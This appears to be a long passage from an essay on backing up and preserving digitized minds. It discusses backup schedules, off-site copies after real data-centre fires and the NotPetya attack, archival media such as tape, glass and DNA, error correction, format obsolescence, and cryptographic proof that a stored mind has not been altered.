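The custodian can keep only some of the nightly copies, spaced so that they are one, two, four and eight days old and so on, each twice as old as the one before. Twelve copies then reach back 2,048 days, more than five years. In Ada's case, the 16-day-old copy would contain the damage and the 32-day-old copy would not. With this spacing, she never loses more than about twice the time for which the damage went unnoticed. Because the copies get older every day, in practice the custodian can only approximate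 this pattern, by deleting some of them. Each extra copy takes up storage and gives a thief another one to steal.

### People restored from different dates

Suppose Ada's newest surviving backup dates from 1 March and her friend Ben's from 20 March. On 10 March Ben lent her money, which she promised to repay by summer. If a disaster destroys them both and they are restored from these backups, Ben will remember the loan and Ada will not. If the backup dates were swapped, she would remember a debt that he had forgotten. With the original dates, if they had married on 10 March, he would wake up married to someone who remembered him only as a friend. Neither of them would be lying, and asking them questions would not settle what had happened.

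Banks have a similar problem when they restore two databases from backups made at different times, because a payment may have left one account without reaching the other. They keep a log of transactions and replay it after restoring the accounts. A log of contracts, messages and public records could settle what Ada owes Ben, but it would not give her any memory of promising it or of falling in love with him.

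Another solution is to restore everyone from the same moment. The custodian would have to be careful with messages in transit. If Ben remembers sending a letter that Ada does not remember receiving, it could still be in the post. But if Ada remembers a letter that Ben has not yet written, their memories conflict. Computer scientists call a set of copies without such conflicts a consistent snapshot. Using a common date would also cause some people to lose memories that the custodian could have saved. Ben would lose another 19 days to match Ada.

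Restored people also depend on others to tell them what happened in the lost interval. Forethought considers a related case, in which an institution facing an unfamiliar or high-stakes decision starts an AI system or a brain emulation in its original state, so that the original values guide the choice. That version needs to learn only the facts that bear on the decision, but the way it learns them may affect its judgment, so Forethought suggests starting several copies and informing them in different ways. Few people would want to be copied for this purpose, but they could insist on hearing about the lost interval from more than one source.

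### Sites that fail together

System administrators often follow the 3-2-1 rule, which is to keep three copies on two kinds of storage, with one copy at another site. With three copies, the data survives even if a second copy fails while the custodian is replacing the first. Using two kinds of storage protects against a fault that affects only one kind, such as a bad batch of disks. The copy at another site protects against the destruction of the main site. NIST advises owners to consider how far away a storage site is, how likely the same disaster is to reach it, and how long it takes to get the data back.

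Keeping copies in separate buildings on the same site may not protect them from a single disaster. On the night of 10 March 2021, a fire started in the power and battery rooms of the hosting company OVH's data centre in Strasbourg. According to BEA-RI's *Rapport d'enquête sur l'incendie au sein du centre de stockage de données* (2022), the official French investigation, the fire destroyed one building and four of the twelve rooms in another, and about 3.6 million websites went offline. The site had smoke detectors but no automatic extinguishers. BTW Media's *The OVHcloud fire showed that data locality is not disaster separation* notes that firefighters needed the power off in all four working buildings, including one that the fire had not damaged. Most services came back within three to four weeks.

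Some customers lost their data permanently, including France Bati Courtage, which had paid for an automatic backup that OVH kept in the same building as the server. BTW Media reports that in April 2025 an appeal court found OVH in breach of contract for failing to preserve the backup and give the customer access to it. The court did not accept that OVH was at fault for failing to put the services in geographically separate places, and the contract's limits on liability reduced the award to €1,800.48. Ada would be wise to have her contract name the sites where her backups are kept.

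Four years later, on 26 September 2025, a fire broke out during work on batteries at a government data centre in Daejeon, South Korea. It stopped 709 government systems, and full recovery took 95 days. Kim's *차단 없이 작업·매뉴얼은 PC 속에…국정자원 화재 '총체적 부실'* summarizes what state auditors found a year later. Of 690 backup facilities, 237 were in the same room as the originals, so some systems lost both. Only 54 of the 709 systems had a disaster recovery system, and staff used just seven of these in the recovery. The auditors put the damage at 351.1 billion won (about $260 million), according to The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026). The data centre had estimated 59.7 billion won.

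The worst loss was G-Drive, which held 858 terabytes of working files for 125,000 officials. Asia Business Daily's *858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost in Fire* quotes an official who said G-Drive was "large-capacity, low-performance storage" and, unlike other systems, had no backup. Tom's Hardware's *South Korean government learns the importance of backups the hard way* found this puzzling, since data centres routinely handle petabytes. Ada's image alone would be larger than G-Drive. If a rich government can decide not to back up 858 terabytes, custodians of millions of minds will be tempted to skip backups too.

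The government has since set recovery time objectives for all its systems. Segye Ilbo's *국가 전산망 마비 부른 '국가정보자원관리원 화재' 1년…달라진 것은* lists four tiers, which allow one hour, 3 to 12 hours, one to five days, and up to three weeks for recovery. The most important systems will run in two data centres at once. By the middle of 2027, another 121 systems in Daejeon will copy their data in real time to a centre in Gongju, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Gov't targets one-hour recovery for key information systems*.

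Real-time copying to another city would have saved the files from the fire, but it helps much less when the damage spreads over the network. In 2017 the Danish shipping company Maersk was hit by NotPetya, malware that posed as ransomware. *Inside a Domain Controller Nightmare* (Bekker, 2018) describes how it spread extremely quickly, encrypted the records computers need to start up, and halted Maersk's operations worldwide. Maersk had about 150 domain controllers, the servers that check who may log in to a Windows network. These servers copy changes to one another so that any of them can replace the others, but NotPetya corrupted them all at once.

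The exception was a server in a remote office in Ghana. The Cipher Brief's *Ruminations on the Most Devastating Cyber Attack in History* reports that a power cut had knocked it offline just before the attack. According to Andy Greenberg's account for *Wired*, the connection from Ghana was too slow to send the data, so staff flew it to Britain. Maersk estimated its losses at $250 million to $300 million, and they would probably have been much larger without the power cut.

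A custodian can write a backup to tape or disk and then unplug it, deliberately isolating the copy as the power cut did by accident. The French data protection authority now recommends keeping at least one copy offline and one at a distant site, and testing that the copies can be restored. Unplugging a copy does not remove malware already in it, which is another reason to keep several generations of backups.

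The table compares six places for a copy. Its entries are judgments based on how each threat does its damage.

| Where the copy is | Fire at the main site | Regional war | Severe solar storm | Worldwide software attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same building | Probably lost | Probably lost | Data survive, power may fail | Lost if connected |
| Another building on the same campus | At risk | Probably lost | Data survive, power may fail | Lost if connected |
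| Another city in the region | Survives | At risk | Data survive, power may fail | Lost if connected |
| Another continent, connected | Survives | Survives | Data survive, power may fail | Probably lost |
| Another continent, unplugged | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives, unless already infected |
| Buried on the Moon, accepting no commands | Survives | Survives | Survives if well shielded | Survives, unless already infected |

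Unlike the other threats, a solar storm mostly affects the recovery time. It disturbs the Earth's magnetic field and drives currents through long power lines, which can damage transformers. It does not wipe disks or tapes inside a building. People whose computers lost power might be dormant for months while engineers repaired the grid, but they would lose little of their past.

### Whole copies or coded pieces

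A custodian can also protect an image without storing several full copies. In the simplest erasure code, the custodian splits the image into halves *A* and *B*, adds them bit by bit to make a third piece, *A* + *B*, and sends each piece to a different site. The custodian can rebuild the image from any two pieces. The three pieces take up one and a half times the space of the image, whereas two full copies, which also survive the loss of any one site, take up twice the space.

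Larger codes do better. Suppose the custodian encodes Ada's petabyte as 15 pieces of 100 terabytes each, any ten of which can rebuild her. The pieces take up half as much space as three whole copies. If each site has an independent 1% chance of being lost before the custodian can repair it, the chance of losing all three whole copies is again one in a million. The chance of losing at least six of the 15 pieces, which would destroy the image, is about one in 200 million.

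Whole copies are safer than the code in a catastrophe. If a war gave every site an even chance of destruction, there would be a 12.5% chance of losing all three copies, but an 85% chance of losing too many pieces for the code to work. For these two schemes, whole copies become safer once each site's chance of loss passes about 7%. A single surviving site with a whole copy can also restore Ada, whereas the code needs ten sites and a working network between them. Even replacing one lost piece means reading ten others, a petabyte in all. Erasure codes therefore save space when protecting against everyday accidents, but a civilization preparing for catastrophe should keep some whole copies too.

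### Isolated copies are older

To update an unplugged copy, someone has to plug it in or replace it. Both take effort, and a connected copy is exposed during the update, so custodians will rarely do either. So the copies most likely to survive a catastrophe will tend to be the oldest.

*Towards Optimal Multi-Level Checkpointing* (Benoit, Cavelan and colleagues, 2017) extends Young's rule to several levels of protection, each with its own error rate λ and cost *C*. The fraction of time lost is roughly the sum of √(2λ*C*) over the levels. Applying Young's rule to each level separately gives a rough schedule. The failure rates and costs in this example are invented, and the cost includes the hours Ada would have to work to pay for the copy.

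| Copy | Ada needs it once in | Cost of each update | Best interval | Average lost interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same building | 1 year | 1 second | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| Another continent, connected | 100 years | 1 minute | 7 days | 3.6 days |
| Unplugged vault | 1,000 years | 1 hour | 174 days | 87 days |

A schedule like this is reasonable for one person, because she will almost certainly never need the vault. For a population, it means the worst disasters also cause the longest lost intervals. If only Ada loses three months, her friends can tell her what happened. If a software attack left only the vault copies, everyone would lose months, and perhaps nobody would know what had happened or how to prevent another attack. If those copies also came from different dates, people would disagree about the months before the attack.

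Custodians could reduce this problem by storing a record of events separately from the minds. News, contracts and diaries take up much less space than a mind image, so a vault could receive them every day through a link that carries data in but accepts no commands. Ada would still have lost three months of memories, but she could read about what happened in that time.

### Storage on the Moon

Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger proposed in 2018 storing data under the Moon's surface as a message to any civilization that might arise on Earth after human extinction. The message would have to last on the order of 100 million years. They suggested that it include human DNA and, ideally, a recording of how humanity was destroyed. This serves a different purpose from backups that survivors could restart within a few years, and it puts no limit on how old the data may be.

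Backups of living people would be difficult to send to the Moon because the connection is slow. In 2013, NASA tested a laser link with a spacecraft orbiting the Moon. The spacecraft sent data to Earth at 622 megabits a second but received it at only 20, and backups would have to go in the slower direction. At that speed, sending Ada's changes from a single day would take 46 days, and sending her whole image would take almost 13 years. Faster links are surely possible, but shipping disks would probably make more sense for a large population.

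The landings so far have been unreliable. Israel's Beresheet lander crashed in 2019 with an archive of millions of pages on board. The American lander Odysseus reached the surface in 2024 and tipped over. In March 2025 Athena, from the same company, also landed on its side and ran out of power within about a day. It carried a miniature data centre from the company Lonestar with eight terabytes of storage, less than Ada would need for one day's changes. Until deliveries become cheap and routine, a copy on the Moon would be years out of date, and Ada would probably want it only as a last resort.

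## Storage that lasts for centuries and formats that can still be run

A backup in a vault may have to wait decades or centuries before anyone needs it, and by then the storage material may have decayed. Better materials solve that problem, but the backup could still be unusable if nobody has a program that can run it.

### A petabyte on five media

Most large archives use magnetic tape. *Data Storage Trends* (Lauhoff and Shahidi, 2026) puts the 2025 price of tape at about $2 per terabyte, against $15 for hard disks and $66 for flash memory. Lauhoff and Shahidi work for IBM, which sells tape systems, and their tape figure covers only the cartridges and assumes the data compress well, which a mind image might not. David Rosenthal, a computer scientist who worked on digital preservation for nearly two decades, gives prices without compression in *Archival Storage* (DSHR's Blog, 2025). A robot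 that loads tapes starts at $20,000, and the 40 cartridges that fill it cost about $4,000 and hold 720 terabytes. Ada's one-petabyte image would need 56 of these cartridges, costing about $5,600. One drive writing 400 megabytes a second would take 29 days to fill them.

The Norwegian company Piql prints data on photographic film as tiny patterns. In 2020 the software-hosting company GitHub stored 21 terabytes of code on 186 reels of this film in a disused coal mine on Svalbard. At that density, Ada would fill almost 8,900 reels. According to a reader's comment on DSHR's Blog, Piql rates the film to last 1,000 years at room temperature and 2,000 if refrigerated.

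Microsoft's Project Silica stores data in glass. Laser pulses lasting femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second) leave marks in hundreds of layers inside a plate two millimetres thick. A microscope reads the marks, and a machine learning program decodes them. The newest results appeared in *Nature* in February 2026. Nature Asia's *Glass offers a clear method for long-term data storage* (2026) reports a writing speed of 65.9 megabits a second and a capacity of 4.84 terabytes for a plate 12 centimetres square. Ada's image is 8 × 10¹⁵ bits, so one machine would need 3.8 years and 207 plates to store it. The team can also use borosilicate, the glass in kitchen cookware, which is cheaper and simpler to write but holds only two terabytes a plate. Black, who directed the research, says in *Project Silica* (2026) that it ended in 2025 and that the laser is the only remaining obstacle to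 a commercial product.

Five-dimensional optical crystal is also laser-marked glass. The five dimensions are each mark's three coordinates, its orientation and how strongly it affects polarized light. A University of Southampton case study for the REF, Britain's assessment of university research, claims 360 terabytes per disc, so Ada would fit on three. Writing them would take far longer than writing Microsoft's plates. In 2021 the Southampton group reported writing at about 230 kilobytes a second, a speed at which one petabyte would take 138 years. The group's commercial offshoot hopes to license the technology, and HotHardware's *SPhotonix Touts 5D Glass Storage To Preserve Data For Billions Of Years* gives early cost estimates of $6,000 for a reader and $30,000 for a writer.

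Synthetic DNA is by far the densest of the five. Yaniv Erlich and Dina Zielinski stored data at 215 petabytes per gram in 2017, so a copy of Ada would weigh about five milligrams. Writing the data is slow, however. In 2019 a team from Microsoft and the University of Washington demonstrated an automatic machine that took 21 hours to write five bytes and read them back. At that pace a petabyte would take 480 billion years. Larger machines would be faster because they can make many strands at once, but Lauhoff and Shahidi still describe DNA storage as slow and expensive.

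| Medium | Space for one petabyte | Time for one machine to write it | What reading requires | Claimed life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tape (LTO-9) | 56 cartridges | 29 days | Tape drive | About 30 years |
| Film | 8,900 reels | No comparable figure | Scanner | 1,000 years or more |
| Laser-written glass | 207 plates | 3.8 years | Microscope and decoding software | Over 10,000 years |
| Five-dimensional crystal | 3 discs | 138 years at the 2021 speed | Special reader, about $6,000 | 13.8 billion years at 190 °C |
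| DNA | 5 milligrams | 480 billion years at the pace of the 2019 machine | Sequencing machine | Thousands of years if cold and dry |

More machines would shorten these times. A hundred glass writers could store Ada in two weeks, but they would need a hundred femtosecond lasers, which Rosenthal says start at around $50,000 each. Lauhoff and Shahidi expect no viable alternative to tape, disk and flash within ten years. Tape makers have an interest in that conclusion, but Rosenthal, who thinks glass has the best chance of the new media, also judged in 2025 that neither glass nor DNA was within five years of the market.

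Reading archived data can cost more than storing it. Rosenthal estimates that Amazon's cheapest archive service charges $10,900 a year to keep a petabyte and $49,550 to take it all out within a month. At that price, if each person took up a petabyte, retrieving the data for a million people would cost about $50 billion.

### From a heating test to 10,000 years

Engineers estimate the life of glass by heating it. Heat speeds up the movement of atoms that blurs the marks, so a plate in an oven ages faster than one on a shelf. For many such processes the time *t* until the marks become unreadable follows the Arrhenius law,

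*t* = *C* × e^(*E*/*kT*),

where *T* is the absolute temperature, *E* is the energy barrier that the atoms must cross, *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *C* is a constant of the material. The logarithm of *t* is then a straight line when plotted against 1/*T*. The engineers measure *t* at several high temperatures, draw the line through the results and extend it to the temperature of the shelf.

Small errors in the oven measurements become large errors when the line is extended to lower temperatures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the marks last 1,000 hours at 500 °C and 100 hours at 550 °C. Extending the line gives a lifetime of about 157,000 years at 290 °C. If the hotter sample had lasted 130 hours, the prediction would be about 31,000 years, a fifth as long.

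The Silica team estimates that its data would remain readable for 10,000 years at 290 °C, and probably longer at room temperature. Microsoft Research's *Project Silica’s advances in glass storage technology* describes an optical method that measures ageing without destroying the sample. The method makes the measurements easier, but the estimate still assumes that the process that blurs the marks at high temperature is also the one that would destroy them in storage. As Nature Asia points out, the estimate leaves out mechanical stress and chemical corrosion. Damp air has badly corroded some medieval church windows at ordinary temperatures, though their glass has a different composition. The Southampton figure of 13.8 billion years relies on a similar but much longer extrapolation.

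The estimates are still good evidence that heat alone will not erase the glass in any period that matters to a civilization, though something else will probably destroy the data first.

### How error-correcting codes work

Even a good medium gets some bits wrong, and a petabyte has a lot of bits. *Keeping Bits Safe* (Rosenthal, 2010) asks how reliable storage must be to have a 50% chance of keeping every bit of a petabyte for a century. Suppose bits flip at random with a half-life of *H* years, like radioactive atoms. The chance that one bit survives the century is 2^(−100/*H*), so the chance that all 8 × 10¹⁵ survive is

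2^(−100 × 8 × 10¹⁵ / *H*).

This equals one half when *H* is 8 × 10¹⁷ years, about 60 million times the age of the universe. To check that a system was this reliable, a laboratory would have to fill a thousand copies of it, wait a year and find only about five flipped bits. Rosenthal concludes that nobody will ever know whether a system meets the target.

Real systems have done far worse. Researchers at CERN, the particle physics laboratory, wrote files to its storage systems, checked them for six months, and found that about one byte in a billion had become permanently corrupt without any recorded error. At that rate, around a million bytes of Ada's image would be corrupt.

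Ada might not notice some of these errors. An error in the last digits of one synapse's strength is smaller than the noise in a living brain. But large archives compress their data, and compression makes each flipped bit do more damage, as Rosenthal wrote in reply to a reader of *A Petabyte For A Century* (2007) on DSHR's Blog. A single error could spoil a whole block of synapses. An error in the program that runs Ada could stop her from starting.

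Error-correcting codes can find and repair such damage. The code that Richard Hamming published in 1950 adds three check bits to every four bits of data. Each check bit records whether a particular group of data bits contains an odd or even number of ones. If one of the seven bits flips, one or more checks fail. The three checks can fail in seven combinations, one for each bit, so the combination shows which bit to flip back.

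Error-correcting codes need proportionally fewer extra bits when they use longer blocks. Claude Shannon's noisy-channel theorem implies that if each stored bit has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about 9% more storage is enough to make the chance of an uncorrected error arbitrarily small, provided the blocks are long enough. Forethought relies on this result when it claims that digital error correction would make errors extremely unlikely even over millions or billions of years.

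A reader challenged the claim, arguing that with any fixed amount of extra storage the data will probably be lost over a long enough period, and asked how much extra storage a petabyte would need to survive a billion years. The reply starts from the error rate of ordinary computer memory, about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ flips per bit per day. It assumes that the custodian stores several copies of each bit and once a day resets all the copies to the majority value.

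| Times each bit is stored | Result for a petabyte after a billion years |
|---|---|
| 1 | Each bit has only a 0.4% chance of never having flipped |
| 3 | About two million errors |
| 5 | 99.99% chance of no error at all |

To survive fires and earthquakes as well, the custodian keeps this fivefold store at each of five sites and replaces any destroyed site within a day. Even if each site has a 0.1% chance of being destroyed each day, the chance that at least one always survives is 99.96%. One petabyte of data takes up 25 petabytes of storage in total.

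The arithmetic is correct, but daily checking means reading 25 petabytes a day for each person, or almost 300 gigabytes a second. Checking once a year would require far less reading. With five copies of each bit, yearly checks would leave about 13 errors after a billion years, but with seven copies the chance of any error would be less than one in a million. A modern error-correcting code would also need far less extra storage than a majority vote among copies.

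The assumption that errors are independent is weaker. *Keeping Bits Safe* reports that every study of real disk failures has found significant correlations between failures, and that researchers found bugs that could lose data in every file system they examined. A fault in the checking program could overwrite good bits with bad ones at all five sites. The scheme also needs a billion years of electricity, spare parts, and people or machines to maintain it.

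A second objection is that a society that uses 96% of its storage for redundancy might lose out to less careful rivals. The reply is that protecting a few crucial files, such as the minds of a few decision-makers, would take little storage. That is true, but it doesn't help everyone else. Protecting eight billion people at 25 petabytes each would take 200 yottabytes, or 200 trillion terabytes.

### Glass in a vault or disks under care

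A custodian who wants to keep an image for 500 years can write it to glass and leave it in storage, or keep it on ordinary disks and regularly check and replace them. Rosenthal, who helped build the preservation system LOCKSS ("lots of copies keep stuff safe"), prefers the disks. He argues that many cheap copies with little in common survive better than one expensive durable copy. Most threats to data have nothing to do with the medium. If the building has a 1% chance of being destroyed each year, glass that could last 10,000 years has a 50% chance of surviving 69 years.

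Manufacturers also earn little by making storage more durable. Disk owners replace their drives after about five years, although the data on them would last about 25, because newer drives hold more in the same space. Seagate once built drives with a 25-year life and found that nobody would pay extra for them. Brian Wilson of the storage company Backblaze calculated that halving the failure rate of his drives was worth about a tenth of one percent of their price.

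Ordinary storage media eventually fail without regular maintenance. Flash cells slowly leak charge, as Rosenthal notes in *Library of Congress Storage Architecture Meeting 2026* (2026), on DSHR's Blog, so a custodian must regularly read and rewrite them. The Library of Congress moves its tapes to new media about every seven years and replaces its tape robots about every 20. If a war or an economic collapse interrupted this work for a century, the custodian's successors might find only failed disks. Glass needs no copying or periodic checks, and Rosenthal accepts that it survives "benign neglect".

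Regularly maintained disks suit accidents that leave the custodian operating. To prepare for a catastrophe that closes every archive, a civilization would also want some copies on durable media at several sites.

### Frequent backups and deletion

Durable media are a poor choice for everyday backups. Rosenthal points out that a backup is useful only until a newer one replaces it, so it does not matter whether the medium would last a decade or a millennium. A tape drive could write Ada's 10 terabytes of daily changes in seven hours, but a glass writer would take 14 days. She would need 14 or 15 glass writers, which would fill more than 700 plates a year, none of them reusable.

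The custodian cannot rewrite glass, which also protects the marks from malware, because the machine that reads them has no laser to alter or erase them. But if Ada asked her custodian to delete her, someone would have to find and destroy every plate, including those in distant vaults and those she shared with other people.

The usual solution is to encrypt each person's image with a separate key and destroy the key when the person asks for deletion. The plates remain, but nobody can read them. Losing the key by accident would also make Ada's backup unreadable, so the custodian has to copy the key, and each copy makes it harder to be certain that the key is gone. Encryption that protects her today may fail in 300 years, and somebody who finds the plates then could restore a person who had asked for deletion.

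### Images that nobody can open

*Digital Preservation Storage Media Requirements* (Tadic, 2026) warned archivists that a storage medium may still be good in 500 years when the data on it are no longer usable. Files depend on programs, programs on operating systems, and operating systems on particular machines, and companies abandon all of these within decades.

Stored data can become inaccessible when there is no working device to read it. The Library of Congress had to build its own "Frankenstation" to copy old floppy disks, according to Digital Humanities Now's *Editors' Choice* (2026). LTO-10 tape drives, the newest generation, cannot read any earlier tapes. Tadic, who runs a digital preservation company, therefore wants more than one company to develop each new medium and customers to be able to own the machines that read it. Laser-written glass does not yet meet either condition.

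People who can read the bits of an old file may still be unable to interpret them. In a 1995 article in *Scientific American*, Jeff Rothenberg of the RAND Corporation imagined his grandchildren in 2045 finding a compact disc that holds the clue to his fortune. They would need a working drive to read the disc. They would also need the program that wrote the file, because a string of bits can stand for text, a picture or anything else.

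Archivists have two main remedies for aging formats. Migration converts the data into a newer format before the old one becomes obsolete. Tadic describes a routine in which the archivist retrieves the old files, converts them, stores the new versions and records which version replaced which. Hardware emulation, which is unrelated to brain emulation, leaves the data unchanged and imitates the old computer in software so that the original program still runs.

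Rothenberg argued for hardware emulation in a 1999 report for the Council on Library and Information Resources. He objected that migration is laborious, must be repeated for every new format, and can corrupt the document each time without anyone noticing. He proposed storing each document with its original software and a description of the hardware, from which future engineers could build an emulator.

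The archivist David Bearman replied the same year, saying that Rothenberg was trying to preserve the wrong thing. He argued that an archive needs records that can serve as evidence of what people did, which doesn't require keeping the old system working. He thought emulation was unnecessary for most documents.

Raymond Lorie of IBM combined the two ideas in what he called a universal virtual computer, an imaginary machine so simple that engineers in any period could write a program to imitate it from its published description. An archive stores each file with a small program for this machine that decodes the file into labelled values. Future readers have to recreate one simple machine instead of thousands of old formats. If they need to run an old program, the archive can supply an emulator of the old hardware, also written for the imaginary machine.

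In *The Cuneiform Tablets of 2015*, Long Tien Nguyen and Alan Kay aimed for a virtual machine whose description fits on a single page, so that a stranger in the far future could build it in an enjoyable afternoon. They tested the idea on Smalltalk-72, a programming system from the 1970s.

### Migrating or emulating Ada

Bearman's objection is much weaker when the stored thing is a mind. A court can use a contract without the word processor that produced it. An image of Ada that nobody can run might help historians, but nobody could restore Ada from it.

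A migration that only rearranges the bytes is harmless, because an engineer can convert the new file back and confirm that every bit matches the old one. Migration becomes risky when the new software represents neurons differently. If the old simulator used four variables for each cell and the new one uses six, the engineers have to choose values for the other two, and perhaps adjust the rest until the cells fire much as they did before. They cannot compare Ada's old and new behaviour step by step, because a brain is probably chaotic. They could check only that she still behaves like herself on average, and that check could easily miss a changed habit or a weakened memory.

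Changes accumulate when a mind is converted repeatedly. If custodians migrated Ada to a new format every 20 years for 500 years, and each migration altered one habit in a hundred, about 22% of her habits would have changed by the end. They can avoid most of this by keeping the original file and converting it directly into the current format when somebody needs her, so that she undergoes one conversion instead of 25. This is much better, but it requires that somebody in the distant future still understand the original format.

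Hardware emulation leaves Ada's file unchanged, but it adds layers that must all keep working. Her image runs on a brain simulator, which runs on an old operating system, which runs on emulated chips, which run on whatever computers exist by then. If each of five layers independently had a 95% chance of working after a century, the whole stack would have a 77% chance. Emulated hardware also usually runs more slowly than the original, and it keeps the original's security holes.

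A one-page machine would be far too slow by itself. Ada's petabyte holds 125 trillion eight-byte values. A simple processor handling a billion values a second would need 35 hours to go through them once. If the simulator advances in steps of one millisecond, the processor would need almost four years to simulate one second of her life.

The simple machine is still worth including because it defines exactly what the simulator does. Future engineers could write a fast version for their own computers and simulate small pieces of brain tissue on both. If the results matched bit for bit, they would have good reason to trust the fast version. This approach combines Rothenberg's idea of keeping the original program with migration's use of modern machines, and it seems the best choice for a backup that may sit unused for centuries.

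Obsolescence mainly threatens the copies in vaults. As long as Ada is running, someone has to maintain the software that runs her, and each new backup will be in the current format. If an update goes wrong, she can report it. The vault copies that would survive a catastrophe are the ones most likely to need old software, so each should include the simulator that was in use when it was made.

### What to store beside the image

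A raw brain scan needs a record of how technicians made it, including the size of each voxel, the order of the slices and the chemicals that stained the tissue. Future scientists would not need the old tracing software, and would probably do better with their own. The scan is the easiest of the three kinds of image to migrate because pictures are simple files, but turning it into a working mind would still be a research project.

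To keep a brain emulation runnable, a vault needs to hold the information that future scientists could not work out from the emulation file alone. This includes the simulator's equations, because without them a value of 0.7 could be the strength of a synapse or the concentration of calcium beside it. The vault should also hold the length of the time step, the learning rules and the simulated body.

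An artificial mind built on a language model needs much less. Programmers can describe the model's structure in a few hundred lines of code, but they also need the tokenizer, a table that turns pieces of text into the numbers the model works with. Without this table, the model would still run, but nobody could match its input and output numbers to words. The mind's own notes may be plain text, which is about as safe from obsolescence as data can be. Any tools it relied on, such as a search engine or another company's model, would probably be gone.

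### Testing a backup without waking anyone

A checksum, a short number computed from a whole file, can show that the bits have not changed but not that they still run. Careful operators of ordinary systems test whether a backup still runs by regularly restoring it on a spare machine. A custodian who did this with Ada's backup would start a second Ada, and would then have to let her go on living or stop her, which might kill someone. Ada's agreement to such tests would matter a great deal, but even with it a custodian could not treat them as routine maintenance.

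Several simpler tests avoid this but prove less. Staff can load the image, check that every connection leads to a cell that exists, and simulate a patch of a few thousand neurons, which is very unlikely to be a person. Simulating a larger patch would be a better test, but nobody knows at what size experience might begin.

The custodian could also test the software on somebody else. If all eight billion people use the same simulator, a fault in it will probably show up in any of them. If 1% of images failed to start, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one failure. The custodian could look for volunteers, though they would not be a random sample. Successful tests on them would also not show whether Ada's own file was damaged.

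Staff could test that file against a recording. When the custodian saves her on Sunday, the simulator could also log her sensory input over the next second, any random numbers it used, and a summary of her resulting brain state. Years later, staff could run the backup for the same second with the same inputs and random numbers, then compare the summaries. If the arithmetic is exactly repeatable, the summaries should match to the last bit, and any difference would reveal a fault.

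The replay would repeat only thoughts that Ada had already had. Philosophers disagree about whether it would add any experience to the world. Nick Bostrom argued in 2006 that two brains in identical states have two streams of experience, so on his view the test would create another second of someone's life and then end it. If the replay adds no experience, the custodian could repeat it every year without harm.

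Even a flawless one-second test run would leave the most important functions untested. Lasting memories take hours or days to form, so a fault in the rules for learning might not appear until a week after waking, when the restored person failed to remember new neighbours. Testers would have to run the mind for a week to rule out such a fault, and by then the person would have a week of new memories and probably a view on whether the test should end.

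## Proving that a stored mind has not been altered

A backup may load and run perfectly even though somebody has altered it. Suppose one custodian stores Ada's backup in 2030 and another takes it out in 2100. Before starting her, the second custodian needs to know whether the bits are the same ones that went into storage, who stored them and when, and whether Ada's mind was intact at that time. Cryptography can answer the first two questions if somebody keeps the evidence up to date, but it offers almost no help with the third.

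### Checking the bits

Ordinary checksums catch accidental changes, but an attacker can get around them. If the checksum is the sum of all the bytes, an attacker can raise one byte and lower another by the same amount, leaving the total unchanged. A cryptographic hash function is a checksum designed to resist such tampering. SHA-256, for example, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit hash, and changing a single bit of the file changes about half the bits of the hash. Nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same hash. If Ada's file still has the hash that the first custodian recorded in 2030, it is the same file, provided that the recorded hash is genuine and the hash function is still secure.

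A hash tree shows where a petabyte image has changed, while a single hash of the whole image would show only that it had changed. The custodian splits the image into a billion one-megabyte blocks, hashes each block, then hashes the results in pairs for 30 rounds until one hash, the root, remains. A change to one block changes every hash above it, so staff can trace the damage down from the root and replace that megabyte from another copy.

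A tree can also cover many people. If Ada, Ben and two neighbours have images with hashes *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, the root is

*R* = H(H(*a*, *b*), H(*c*, *d*)).

To prove that Ada's image belongs under *R*, the custodian needs only *b* and H(*c*, *d*). Anyone can compute *a* from her image, combine it with *b*, combine the result with H(*c*, *d*), and check whether this gives *R*. For eight billion people, the proof takes 33 hashes, or about a kilobyte. Gondrom, Brandner and Pordesch (2007) use trees of this kind in *Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)*, an internet standard for proving the age of archived data. They note that deleting one item does not affect the proof for the others, so Ben could have his image erased without weakening the evidence for Ada's.

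### Who stored it, and when

A digital signature links a hash to whoever holds a particular private key. In a toy example of RSA, one of the oldest methods, the signer publishes the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps the number 7 secret. To sign the hash 4, the signer computes 4⁷ = 16,384 and divides by 33, and the remainder, 16, is the signature. Anyone can check it by computing 16³ = 4,096 and dividing by 33, which leaves the original hash, 4, as the remainder. A forger who can factor 33 into 3 × 11 can work out the secret 7. Real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long, which no existing computer can factor.

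The signature does not prove the date, because the signer chooses what date to write. A custodian who altered Ada in 2040 could sign the result as a backup from 2030. *How to time-stamp a digital document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) proposes a linked scheme meant to make such back-dating infeasible, even with the help of a dishonest time-stamping service. The custodian sends the service only Ada's hash, so the service never sees her image. The service adds the time and a hash of the previous customer's certificate, signs the new certificate, and later tells the custodian who the next customer was. To insert a back-dated certificate, the service would have to break the link between two real ones, and the customers who hold them could expose it.

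The links are not enough by themselves. *Some Timestamping Protocol Failures* (Just, 1998) describes an attack in which a customer and the service collude. Publicity is a better defence. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) explain that to show a document existed before some moment, its owner must use it to cause an event that other people can observe. To show that it was made after some moment, the owner must include something that nobody could have predicted before then. Ada's custodian could put Sunday's lottery numbers in the record and print the record's hash in Monday's newspapers. But the numbers would date only the record, so a dishonest custodian could attach them to a month-old image.

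### Why the proof expires

Hash functions weaken as mathematicians find better attacks. In 2017, *The First Collision for Full SHA-1*, by Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues, presented two different PDF documents with the same SHA-1 hash. They were the first such pair, called a collision, found for the 1995 standard. Finding a collision by trial and error takes about 2ⁿᐟ² attempts for a hash of *n* bits, or 2⁸⁰ for SHA-1, and the team's method was about 100,000 times faster. TLSeminar's *Understanding and Securing TLS* gives its estimated cost as $110,000. NIST had deprecated SHA-1 six years earlier, but people were still using it to sign documents and check backups.

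An outsider could not use a collision to replace Ada's stored backup, because that would require a file matching a hash that is already fixed, which nobody can produce even with SHA-1. But the person who prepares the backup could make a faithful image and an altered one with the same hash, have an inspector sign the faithful one, and then swap them. The signature would be valid for both. The 2017 method required the two files to be almost identical, but in 2020 Gaëtan Leurent and Thomas Peyrin demonstrated one that works on any two files if the attacker can add some bytes to each.

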